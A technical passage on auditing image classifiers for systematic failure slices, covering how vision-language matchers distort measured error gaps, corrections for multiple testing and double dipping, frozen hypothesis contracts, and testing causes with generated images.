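The choice of matcher affected precision far more than the choice of language model for writing the hypotheses, which changed it by only 0.02. Matching 100 hypotheses against 100,000 images would take about 17 minutes with SigLIP, 28 hours with Qwen and 35 days with GPT-4o.

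Fixed tags take less work when there are many hypotheses, because one round of tagging serves every combination. In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues have a program check that each tag GPT returns is on the allowed list. This catches malformed tags, but not a sitting bear tagged as standing. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, use CLIP to assign the tags, which takes less computing. In earlier work, they found that CLIP tagged age and gender well in celebrity portraits but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who were often partly hidden or badly lit. A matcher that works on one dataset therefore needs to be checked again on the next.

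People are the most reliable judges of whether an image fits a hypothesis, but they can't look at every image. Johnson and colleagues ranked images by CLIP similarity to each hypothesis, inspected up to 80 of the most similar and kept the first 40 that fitted. Labellers used a written guide to decide borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the image had to show a person, with food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. The labellers didn't know the classifier's error rate on the images they chose. For 44 of the 180 hypotheses, they found fewer than 15 matching images, too few to estimate the performance gap.

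### How matching errors hide a failure

For example, a class might have 1,000 images, 100 of which belong to a slice. If the classifier gets 50% of the slice and 10% of the other 900 images wrong, it makes 140 errors, so the class error is 14%. The true performance gap between the slice and the whole class is then 36 points.

Suppose a matcher finds 80% of the slice but also wrongly includes 10% of the other images. It selects 80 images from the slice, with 40 classifier errors, and 90 from outside it, with 9 errors. The matched set has 49 errors in 170 images, or 29%, so the measured gap is only about 15 points. With a 20-point threshold, a real failure would go unreported.

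The general formula needs four quantities. Let p be the slice's share of the class, r the share of the slice that the matcher finds, f the share of the rest that it wrongly admits, and q its precision, meaning the share of the matched set that really belongs to the slice. Then

$$q = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Write e_S for the error rate in the slice and e_R for the error rate in the rest. If the matcher's mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's, the matched set has an error rate of q·e_S + (1 − q)·e_R, while the whole class has p·e_S + (1 − p)·e_R. Subtracting gives the measured gap, (q − p)(e_S − e_R). A perfect matcher has q = 1, so the true gap is (1 − p)(e_S − e_R), and

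$$\frac{\text{measured gap}}{\text{true gap}} = \frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{p\,(r-f)}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

In the example, this ratio is 0.07/0.17, or 41%.

Most of the error in the measured gap comes from examples the matcher wrongly admits. Finding the whole slice instead of 80% of it would raise the measured gap from 15 points to 17, while halving the wrong admissions would raise it to 22. With no wrong admissions, the gap would be correct however many slice members the matcher missed. The error is worst for rare slices, because even a small share of the examples outside the slice can outnumber those inside it. If the slice made up 2% of the class instead of 10%, the same matcher would measure a gap of 5 points when the true gap was 39.

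Chen and colleagues' argument that a few wrong tags don't change a slice's average is weaker when the property is rare. Suppose a tagger is right 95% of the time on images with and without the property. If 40% of the class has the property, the measured gap between the slice's average and the class's average is 88% of the true gap. If only 3% has it, the measured gap is 35% of the true one. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the share of wrongly included images stays the same.

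Gannamaneni and colleagues saw this effect on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with human-annotated attributes. They tested whether a public classifier recognised each picture as a person. It was right 94% of the time but often labelled people in hats as objects. According to the annotations, 2,947 pictures showed women in hats, and the classifier got 69% of them wrong. CLIP tagged 7,393 pictures as women in hats, so at most 40% of those tags could match the annotations. The classifier's measured error on the pictures CLIP tagged was 38%.

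### How a matcher can create a gap

The formula assumes that the matcher's choices are unrelated to how hard each image is for the classifier. If the matcher selects hard images disproportionately often, it can produce a gap for a property that has no effect. Suppose 20% of a class is hard, with 50% error, and the rest is easy, with 5% error. The class error is again 14%. If half of a matched set consists of hard images, its error is 27.5%, which is 13.5 points above the class error. Checking that every matched image has the property wouldn't expose the problem, because all of them might have it.

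LADDER is vulnerable to this because its score is computed from the classifier's own features. The projection π and the classifier's final layer both compute weighted sums of these features, Φ(x). If tubes and collapsed lungs occur together in the training data, the "tube" score may partly measure how strongly the classifier detects a collapsed lung. The low-scoring X-rays would then include some that have a tube but only faint signs of disease. This may partly explain why LADDER's automatic slice exaggerated the failure on patients without tubes. Scoring the images with the joint embedding's own image encoder would remove the score's direct dependence on the classifier's features.

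An encoder separate from the classifier can still favour images that are easy or hard for the classifier. Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of retrieving images with CLIP for five hypotheses. One ranked images by their similarity to the hypothesis, such as "a photo of a giraffe with zebras". The other ranked them by how much better they fitted the hypothesis than the plain class prompt, "a photo of a giraffe". People confirmed that 75% of the images from the second method fitted the hypothesis, compared with 48% from the first. But among these confirmed images, the classifier was right on only 30% from the second method, compared with 47% from the first.

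The first method tends to find clear, typical views. The classifier detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each slice with a sample of its class retrieved in the same way. With this comparison, 51% of the participants' hypotheses in their user study counted as correct. The figure fell to 37% when they compared each slice with the whole class instead, and rose to 68% when they also switched to the second retrieval method.

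### Matching something that is absent

Embedding models are poor at negation, so searching for "a chest X-ray without a chest tube" may well return X-rays with tubes. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested CLIP on multiple-choice questions, each with four descriptions of a photograph. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description mentioned something present, but only 3% of the time when it mentioned that something was absent. Random guessing would give 25%. Larger and newer embedding models did no better. Two medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, lost 15.8% and 33.2% of their performance on chest X-rays when the choice involved negation.

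The training captions are one cause of CLIP's trouble with negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure that at most 0.7% of them contain negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that those that do often fail to match their images. Training batches also rarely contained pairs like "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so attending to "dog" and "grass" was usually enough to match a caption to its image.

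Recent fixes for negation help only somewhat. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) ran 900 short negated queries against 25,000 photographs. CLIP's top result satisfied the whole query about 46% of the time. The text encoder registers the negation, since a linear classifier using its intermediate layers could separate negated from ordinary captions with 99% accuracy. Shifting the text representations in the "negated" direction raised the success rate to about 54%, roughly the same as a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples. Another fine-tuned version, ConCLIP, sometimes returned pictures unrelated to the query. In June 2026, *HANCLIP* reported that, with the strongest model it tested, its method ranked the correct image first for 46.29% of negated queries, up from 43.75%. Such benchmarks understate performance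 because they count only one image as correct even when others fit.

Avoiding negated queries is safer. LADDER does this by taking the images that score low for a tube. With a VLM, one can ask "Is a chest tube visible?" and use 1 − c as the score for absence. For a mixed description such as "a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier", Sammani and colleagues ask one question about the scene, which should get a "yes", and another about the cashier, which should get a "no". They developed this method to judge search results, but it would work equally well for matching.

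A low score can also mean that the tube is faint or the image is blurred. If blurred images are also harder to classify, the "no tube" slice will contain extra hard cases, and the gap will look larger than it is.

### Small objects

An image-level score can miss a small detail because it summarises the whole picture. *GH-ESD* instead gives the VLM the coordinates of a region and asks about that region. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", precision at 10 was 0.80 with regions and 0.60 with whole images. This is a difference of two images in the top ten for a single hypothesis, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. There is still good reason to expect a benefit, because one hidden face in a crowd may have little effect on the image's score, and a detector's correct results on the other faces can mask its error on that one.

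Gannamaneni and colleagues do something similar by cropping each pedestrian before CLIP assigns the tags. For an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, cropping mainly helps the matching. Ghosh and colleagues shrink chest X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels for their classifier, and a thin tube may be hard to see at that size. A matcher could instead examine full-resolution crops of the chest. Hypotheses about the background still need the whole image, since a tight crop around a bird removes the water behind it.

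### Auditing a matcher and correcting the gap

A small hand-labelled sample can show how much to trust a matcher, and often makes it possible to correct for its errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues labelled 60 samples per attribute, and the procedure below builds on theirs.

1. **Write the labelling guide.** Settle borderline cases in advance, such as a tube that is only partly in the frame.
2. **Sample both sides of the cut-off.** Within the class, draw at least 60 images at random from the matched set and 60 from the unmatched set. The top-ranked matches alone would make the matcher look too good. The labellers shouldn't see the matching scores or the classifier's answers.
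3. **Measure precision on each side.** Let q be the share of matched images that belong to the slice, and u the share of unmatched images that don't.
4. **Correct the error rate.** With e_M and e_U as the classifier's error rates on the full matched and unmatched sets, Gannamaneni and colleagues' formula for the slice error is

$$e_S = \frac{u\,e_M - (1-q)\,e_U}{q + u - 1}$$

Subtracting the class error from the slice error gives the corrected gap. In the worked example, q is 47%, u is 97.6%, e_M is 28.8% and e_U is 11.0%. The formula correctly returns a slice error of 50% and a gap of 36 points.

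5. **Reject uninformative matchers.** If q + u is close to 1, an image is about as likely to belong to the slice whether the matcher selects it or not, and the formula divides by almost nothing. This check removed "wearing a hat, pale skin", the worst CelebA slice before correction, because CLIP could barely recognise pale skin.
6. **Work out the uncertainty.** With 60 matched images, an estimate of q around 47% could be off by 13 points either way. The corrected gap could then be anywhere from about 27 to 51 points, before allowing for chance in the classifier's own error rates, which needs a significance test. Four times as many labels would halve the uncertainty in q.
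7. **Check for a link with difficulty.** Compare the classifier's error rate on slice members that the matcher found with its error rate on those it missed, and do the same for non-members that it admitted and rejected. If the rates differ clearly, the formula in step 4 doesn't hold.

On CelebA, the correction raised the estimated error for women in hats from 38% to 61%, closer to the true 69%. It improved the estimates for five of the seven top slices, but six of the corrected estimates were too high. For people in hats without beards, it estimated 69% when the true figure was 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimates the safer mistake, which is reasonable when choosing what to investigate but less so when choosing what to spend money on repairing.

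Their full formula has extra terms for a link between the matcher's errors and the classifier's. They leave these out in practice because estimating them takes too much labelling. In the worked example, only 2.4% of the unmatched images belong to the slice, so finding 30 that the matcher missed would take about 1,250 labels. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off should find them with fewer labels. If step 7 reveals a link, the slice error has to be estimated directly from the hand-labelled images, weighting each by the number of images it represents.

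## Testing whether the classifier really fails there

Errors can cluster by chance, so a high error rate in a matched set doesn't prove that the classifier has a systematic weakness. Testing has to separate these chance clusters from failures that will recur on new images.

### Why the data that suggested a hypothesis can't test it

Suppose a classifier missed 6 of the 10 collapsed lungs in patients over 80, so a program proposes age as the cause. Testing that idea on the same ten X-rays, which statisticians call double dipping, will give the same 60% error rate regardless of how often the classifier fails on other patients over 80.

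Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated double dipping in *Inference conditional on selection*. They used each dataset both to choose what to estimate and to compute an ordinary 90% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. In one simulation, a regression tree divided the data into regions within which outcomes were similar, much as a slice search does. The interval for a region contained the true value in only 36% of the datasets when the data had no real differences, and in 91% when the differences were strong. Double dipping therefore does the most harm when the failure is weak or absent.

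Language models that revise their own analyses have the same problem. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and let each model change its analysis over ten rounds after seeing the results. The final analyses found a significant effect in 11.1% of the experiments, when 5% would be expected. The rate fell to 6.8% when the models had to choose the analysis for each batch of data before seeing its outcomes. The rate for the models' first analyses, which involved no search, was 7.5%, so choosing the analysis in advance removed essentially all the inflation from searching.

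New data also test the wording of a hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues showed that a classifier can do badly on the examples a discovery method returns but not on the full set that fits the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovery as a source of hypotheses and looks for all the examples relevant to a hypothesis before validating it.

### Splitting the data

A pipeline that both diagnoses and repairs a classifier needs three sets of labelled data, in addition to the training set.

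| Data | Use | When to open them |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Proposing hypotheses, choosing cut-offs, trying out repairs | At any time |
| Verification | Testing the hypotheses | Once the hypotheses and tests are fixed |
| Confirmation | Comparing the repaired classifier with the original | Once, after choosing the repair |

Training images are unsuitable even for exploration. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep networks often fit them almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to study. The split should happen before anyone looks for failures, and all X-rays from one patient should go into the same set so that the verification data doesn't contain near-copies of the images that suggested the hypothesis.

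*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) used a similar design to find subgroups on which a classifier ranks cases badly. It divided each dataset into four equal parts, one each for training, discovery, significance testing and final evaluation.

The great advantage of splitting is that the exploration can be completely informal. Neufeld and colleagues explain that ordinary tests remain valid on the held-out part however the analyst chose the question. This suits language models, since nobody can write down a formula for how they get from captions to a hypothesis. The disadvantage is that the exploration examples don't make the test more precise.

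A verification set also becomes less reliable if a program adapts each hypothesis to the result of the previous test, because the new hypothesis partly reflects the quirks of that set. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that standard corrections for multiple tests don't cover this dependence. Their method, REUSE, compares proposed changes to a system with the current version on a fixed evaluation set. It returns only its decision, not the scores, and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

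Reuse then becomes possible, but the error allowance for each comparison shrinks quickly. With a total error allowance of 5% and one candidate per round, REUSE allows 1.25% for the first comparison. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, the allowance is about one in a million. In 200-round searches for a better classifier, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none of those that REUSE accepted. For a pipeline with a modest number of hypotheses, testing them all together and collecting fresh data for the next round is simpler.

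### What a fixed threshold lets through

Many pipelines accept a slice when its error rate exceeds the class's by a fixed amount. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of a class wrong, and the rule requires a slice to be at least 10 points worse. A slice of 10 images then passes with two or more errors. If the classifier has no special difficulty with these images, the chance of this is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} = 26\%$$

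The same calculation for other sizes gives the number of harmless slices that would pass by chance.

| Images in slice | Errors needed | Chance of passing | False alarms in 200 slices | False alarms in 3,666 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 53 | 967 |
| 40 | 8 | 4.2% | 8 | 154 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 7 |

The last column uses the number of slices that HiBug2 returned on *GH-ESD*'s detection benchmark. Overlap between slices doesn't change these averages, but it makes false alarms cluster, because one group of images that happens to have a high error rate can belong to a dozen slices.

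False alarms can easily outnumber real failures. Suppose that 10 of 200 ten-image slices have a true error rate of 30% and the other 190 are harmless. The rule would flag about 8 or 9 of the real failures and 50 of the harmless slices, so 85% of the flagged slices would be false alarms. No threshold works well for slices this small. Requiring a 20-point difference would reduce the false alarms to 13 but miss nearly four in ten of the real failures.

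### Correcting for the number of tests

A significance test accounts for the size of the slice. Its p-value is the probability of seeing at least this many errors if the slice were no harder than the rest of the class. Analysts often accept a result when the p-value is below 0.05, but this limit is meant for a single test. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, calculate that eight independent tests of harmless slices have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

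The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the slices that a pipeline flags. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with the limit

$$\frac{k}{m} \times \alpha$$

where α is the tolerated false discovery rate. It then finds the last p-value that falls within its limit, and accepts that slice and every slice above it. The invented example below has eight slices, a class error of 10% and α = 0.05.

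| Rank | Images | Errors | Error rate | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.0146 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 | 22.5% | 0.0155 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.13 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.26 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 0.37 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.050 |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts the top three slices, including the second, whose p-value is above its own limit. The fixed 10-point rule would have accepted six slices, and an uncorrected limit of 0.05 would have accepted four. The Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with α/m, would have accepted only the first. Four of the slices have the same 20% error rate, but their p-values range from 0.0146 to 0.26 because the slices differ in size.

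The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this is stricter than necessary for flagging problems, since a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a group is safe. A false flag here leads to an unnecessary investigation, so a false discovery rate of 5% or 10% is reasonable for deciding what to examine further.

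Slices from the same dataset often overlap, so their tests may not be independent. Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which holds under any dependence between tests. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.7 for eight tests and 8.8 for 3,666. In the example, it would leave only the top slice.

Siegl and colleagues obtain their p-values by drawing 1,000 random subsets with the same size and class balance as the slice, and counting how many the classifier does at least as badly on. This works for measures such as AUC that have no simple formula. But 1,000 draws can't measure probabilities much below 0.001, and the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the smallest of 3,666 p-values is 0.000014, so a search that large needs many more draws or an exact calculation.

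A significant difference may still be too small to matter. Chung and colleagues therefore also require a minimum effect size, which is the difference in the classifier's average loss relative to how much the loss varies between examples. Even so, the top five slices that one of their methods found in a census dataset included two with only seven and five people. Anyone planning a repair should also set a minimum slice size.

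The test must also match the claim. The p-values in the table are for a test of whether a slice has a higher error rate than its class, by any amount. To test whether the gap exceeds 10 points, the calculation has to assume an error rate of 20%, which is 10 points above the class's rate. The p-value for the top slice, with 12 errors in 40 images, then rises from 0.0004 to 0.09. There is strong evidence that the classifier does worse on this slice, but not that the gap exceeds 10 points.

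### How many examples a test needs

To plan a test, an engineer has to choose the smallest gap worth detecting and an acceptable chance of missing it. Let p₀ be the class error and p₁ the slice error. The approximate number of slice examples needed is

$$n = \left( \frac{z_\alpha \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2$$

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the failure. For a 20-point gap, with 10% error in the class and 30% in the slice, this gives

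$$n = \left( \frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.458}{0.20} \right)^2 \approx 20$$

An exact calculation gives 25, because errors come in whole numbers and the approximation is rough for small samples. The formula treats the class error as known, which is reasonable if the class is much larger than the slice.

These 25 examples are enough to test only one hypothesis. With a Bonferroni correction, each slice needs about 65 examples for 200 hypotheses and about 87 for 3,666. Because the number grows slowly, a long list of hypotheses is practical to test when the slices are large. Finding enough examples is harder when the property is rare. If it appears in 5% of the class, 65 slice examples require about 1,300 labelled images of that class in the verification data alone.

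Matching errors raise the number of examples needed much faster. The matcher in the earlier worked example shrank the measured gap to 41% of its true size. A 20-point gap would look like 8 points, and testing even a single hypothesis would take roughly 100 matched examples. It may be cheaper to have people check the matches than to collect four times as many images.

### Testing for a trend instead of a gap

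*GH-ESD* tests whether errors become more common as examples fit the hypothesis better, instead of using a fixed error threshold. It argues that normal error rates vary too much between patterns for one threshold to suit them all, and that a high rate may only reflect poor matching of examples to the hypothesis.

The test keeps the examples with a matching score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It then slides a window along the sorted list and fits a straight line to the scores and errors in each window, skipping windows with fewer than about five examples. *GH-ESD* takes the steepest upward slope across windows and accepts the hypothesis if that slope exceeds 0.2.

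A simple model helps to interpret the number. Suppose the score c is well calibrated, so that a share c of the examples with that score really belong to the slice. With e_S and e_R again as the error rates inside and outside the slice, the expected error at score c is

$$c\,e_S + (1-c)\,e_R = e_R + c\,(e_S - e_R)$$

The slope is then e_S − e_R, and a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a 20-point difference between the slice and everything else.

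The formula also implies that the test could reject a severe failure because the matching was too good. The slope exists because higher-scoring examples are more likely to belong to the slice. If a very good matcher put only true members above 0.5, the error rate might be 50% at every score, and the slope would be zero. This is most likely for yes-or-no properties, such as whether a chest tube is visible.

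On the detection benchmark, the trend test improved F1, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 3.7% over error-rate thresholds, and it was less sensitive to the choice of threshold. *GH-ESD* also tests a variant based on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently errors rise with the score without assuming a straight-line relationship. The variant uses windows of several sizes and requires a correlation of at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05. Its F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope, and it remained stable after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

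Taking the largest slope over many windows raises the risk of false positives. Suppose 200 matched examples have scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the error rate is 10% at every score. A single line fitted to all 200 has about a 9% chance of a slope above 0.2. In a window of 50 examples, that chance rises to about 43%, because the scores cover a much narrower range and one or two errors can tilt the line sharply. With four non-overlapping windows, the chance that at least one has a slope above 0.2 is about 90%. A sliding window creates even more chances for a false positive.

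One published result may be an example of this. For faces partly hidden by objects, the largest slope was 1.32, although two error rates can't differ by more than 1. An uneven relationship between scores and slice membership could produce such a slope, but so could a chance run of errors in a narrow window.

The benchmark can't show how often the trend test would raise a false alarm in practice, because its makers replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct ones for every object outside the experts' slices. A hypothesis unrelated to any known failure therefore has almost no errors from which a false trend could arise, while on ordinary data such errors would remain. The 3.7% gain shows only that the trend test ranks hypotheses well with those errors removed.

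A permutation test would solve the problem with little computation. The program would shuffle the errors among the matched examples, recompute the largest slope over all the windows, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest slope is at least as steep as the one in the unshuffled data. This accounts for the search over windows, and Benjamini-Hochberg can then account for the number of hypotheses. The Spearman variant needs the same test if it picks the best result from several window sizes.

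### Freezing the hypothesis before the test

A separate verification set is little help if the program can change the slice definition or the test after seeing the result. EvalRx, by Liu and colleagues, prevents this with a frozen contract. An agent turns its exploratory findings into one to three hypotheses and fixes five things for each. A contract for the pneumothorax classifier might look like this:

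| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier misses more collapsed lungs when no chest tube is visible |
| Slice rule | Pneumothorax X-rays with a tube score below 0.3 |
| Expected direction | Higher error than for all pneumothorax X-rays |
| Test | Exact binomial test, minimum gap of 10 points, 5% false discovery rate |
| Evidence grade | Observational |

The slice rule has to be executable so that a program can select the same cases each time. The evidence grade limits how strong the conclusion can be. A gap measured on existing images is observational evidence, while a controlled change to the image can provide intervention evidence.

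EvalRx returns one of three verdicts. A hypothesis is supported if the effect has the expected direction, reaches the minimum size, remains significant after correction for multiple tests and satisfies the task's rules. It is refuted if the evidence contradicts the prediction, and inconclusive otherwise.

When slices are small, "refuted" and "inconclusive" need to be separate verdicts. With 4 errors in 40 images, the observed error rate equals the 10% class average, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 24%. The true error rate could still be more than 10 points above that average, so the verdict should be inconclusive. With 18 errors in 200 images, the upper limit is about 14%, which would justify rejecting the claim of a 10-point gap.

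A frozen test can still be the wrong one. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that language-model agents can make subtle statistical errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests. In EvalRx, an agent chooses among several types of test, so someone with statistical training should approve the choice before the contract takes effect.

Liu and colleagues describe a run on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, with the small model Gemma-4-E2B. The system made 26 measurements of the model's behaviour and passed nine signals on for screening. Only one remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, with an effect of 0.44 and a p-value of about one in a million. The agent then formed two hypotheses, one about calculation errors and one about consistency across datasets, and the frozen tests supported both.

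The correction should cover all 26 measurements if their relation to the errors helped decide which nine to forward. Correcting for only nine would make the first limit 0.0056 instead of 0.0019. The choice makes no difference here, because the surviving signal would pass a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 tests. It could matter for weaker signals, such as some of the seven that survived from 44 measurements in a word-sorting task.

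### When slices are too small to split

Liu and colleagues concede a serious weakness in these experiments. EvalRx allows for a separate verification set, but the reported runs didn't use one. The system tested its hypotheses on the same exploration data it had used to form them, and used unseen cases only for the final check of the repair.

They explain that the validation sets contained few examples of each failure. In pilot runs, testing on held-out data left fewer supported hypotheses to guide repairs, which they attribute to the small samples.

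The concern about sample size is legitimate. If the classifier's error rate is 10% on the class and 30% on the slice, a test at the 5% level with 20 examples detects the failure 76% of the time. If half of those examples are used for exploration, a test on the remaining 10 detects it only 35% of the time.

However, the pilot results don't show that the lost hypotheses were true. False hypotheses would also fail on held-out data, which is the purpose of the test. Real effects that lack enough evidence can already be marked "inconclusive". Moving the test back to the exploration data produces more supported hypotheses, but gives no way to tell which are real.

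The contract only partly compensates, because it stops the agent from changing the test after seeing the verdict, but the agent has already seen the pattern being tested. A test that only measures the original association again is almost guaranteed to support the hypothesis. Changing the inputs and running the model again provides some fresh evidence, although the cases are the same. On the audio benchmark MMAU, the system refuted one hypothesis and found two inconclusive, so testing did not automatically confirm what the agent proposed.

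The ChartQA signal is too strong for double dipping to explain easily, but the two hypotheses built on it still needed testing on new cases. A "supported" hypothesis in these experiments is therefore best read as a reason to try a repair rather than an established diagnosis. The repair results are less vulnerable to double dipping because they come from unseen cases.

A pipeline can avoid this compromise when the candidates are a fixed list of tag combinations, by testing the whole list on all the data and correcting for its length. Goeman and Solari (2022) prove in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* that some method of this kind is always at least as powerful as splitting. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, may not be that method. With 3,666 candidates, it needs about 87 examples of a slice. Splitting the data and testing three frozen hypotheses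 needs about 33 verification examples per slice, or 66 in total if exploration uses the same number. When a language model writes hypotheses freely, there is no list to correct for, so splitting is the practical choice.

When data keep arriving, He and colleagues' rule lets researchers use every example for both testing and exploration. A hospital could freeze its hypotheses before opening each month's X-rays, test them on those X-rays, and then release the images for exploration. When no new data arrive, the matcher can search unlabelled archives for more X-rays that fit the frozen hypothesis, and radiologists can label those. Because the search targets one slice, finding the missing examples might take 50 labels instead of 1,000. The radiologists must keep every image that fits the description, including those the classifier gets right.

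## Testing causes with generated and edited images

Verifying a performance gap does not establish its cause. A classifier may do badly on photographs of flies on flowers because it relies on the flower, or because those flies tend to be small, blurred or seen from above. Changing only the flower would show whether the classifier relies on it. Image generators and editors make such experiments easier, but they often change other features of the image too.

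### Generating images from a failure hypothesis

Wiles and colleagues built the first full pipeline of this kind. They examined ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, with the image generator Imagen and the captioner Flamingo. The pipeline needs no dataset, because the generator's prompt supplies the label for every image. For the class "fly", it works like this:

1. Imagen makes images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
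2. The program collects the errors. It counts an image only if the classifier's top three labels include neither the true class nor a close relative in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. It groups the errors by wrong label and can then cluster similar images.
3. Flamingo sees three photographs with handwritten captions and describes the errors in the same style. Each caption must begin with the original prompt, so it always names the true class.
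4. Imagen makes new images from the caption, and the program compares their failure rate with the baseline.
5. The program shortens the caption. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. The program tries each sentence alone, keeps the one that causes the most failures and drops its adjectives, which left "it is on a flower".

Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random and chose one wrong label to investigate for each.

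| Prompt | All failures | Chosen wrong label | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee, 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee, 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chainlink fence, 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chainlink fence, 1.73% | 1,200 |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard, 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard, 0.0032% | 625,000 |

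The image counts are so high because the team generated images until 20 had received the chosen wrong label, which takes about nine million images at a rate of 0.00022%. Twenty errors still give only a rough estimate. The flower made the bee label 497 times as common, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 270 to 920. Testing the overall failure rate takes far fewer images. If the baseline of 0.48% is already known, 73 images of flies on flowers would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4.11%.

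The fly and the crayfish also illustrate different faults. The fly failure looks like a spurious correlation, because a flower is not evidence of a bee. A picture of a crayfish in a net does contain a net, and Wiles and colleagues attribute that failure to the classifier's inability to tell which object is the main subject.

### Whether the failures occur in real photographs

A failure on Imagen's pictures could be specific to Imagen, so Wiles and colleagues also generated 30 images per prompt with DALL·E 2. The classifier labelled nine of the flies on flowers as bees and none of the plain flies. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand, so the effect isn't specific to Imagen.

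The test on real photographs was much weaker. The team used Google Image Search to find 30 photographs for each query. Adding the flower to the query raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to two, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish labelled as chainlink fences from zero to four. If the flower had no effect, both bee errors would fall in the flower group 25% of the time. If the net had no effect, all four crayfish errors would fall in the net group 5.6% of the time. Two errors in 30 are compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 22%, and zero errors with any rate up to 12%.

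The paper's appendix reports a larger, more informative test. Wiles and colleagues ran the pipeline on 36 more pairs of true and wrong labels, then downloaded the first 100 search results for each prompt and tested five versions of ResNet-50 on them. In six pairs, some photographs received the predicted wrong label, and in all six the rate was higher with the longer description. The clearest case was robins, which the classifiers labelled as hummingbirds in 1.1% of ordinary photographs and 10.3% of those from the search for flying robins. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of six rises out of six would be 1 in 64.

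In the other 30 pairs, no photograph received the predicted wrong label with either prompt. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs. That is plausible for rare errors, but six of these 30 descriptions had produced the wrong label in more than 10% of generated images. For example, the classifier labelled 75% of the generated images of white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, so a hundred photographs of such envelopes should have produced dozens of errors. Either the search results didn't match the description or the generated envelopes were unlike real ones. Someone would have to look at both sets of images to find out which.

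### How the generator distorts the test

Generated images are easier to classify than real ones. The classifier misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet's test photographs, but less than 1% of the generated images for each class. Even for generated images of flies on flowers, the failure rate was 4.11%, lower than for ordinary photographs of flies. Wiles and colleagues think the generator favours typical, conservative views. Failure rates on generated images are therefore useful for comparing prompts, but don't predict the error rate in use.

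The generator also gets the frequency of features wrong. An estimated 1 in 10,000 crayfish turn blue, but 9 of the 100 generated crayfish the team inspected were blue. A search based on such images will spend too much effort on blue crayfish and too little on whatever the generator rarely produces. For example, the pipeline missed a failure on Persian cats in snow. When the researchers tried that prompt manually, the overall failure rate was 8.15%, nearly 13 times the rate for the green background the pipeline had found.

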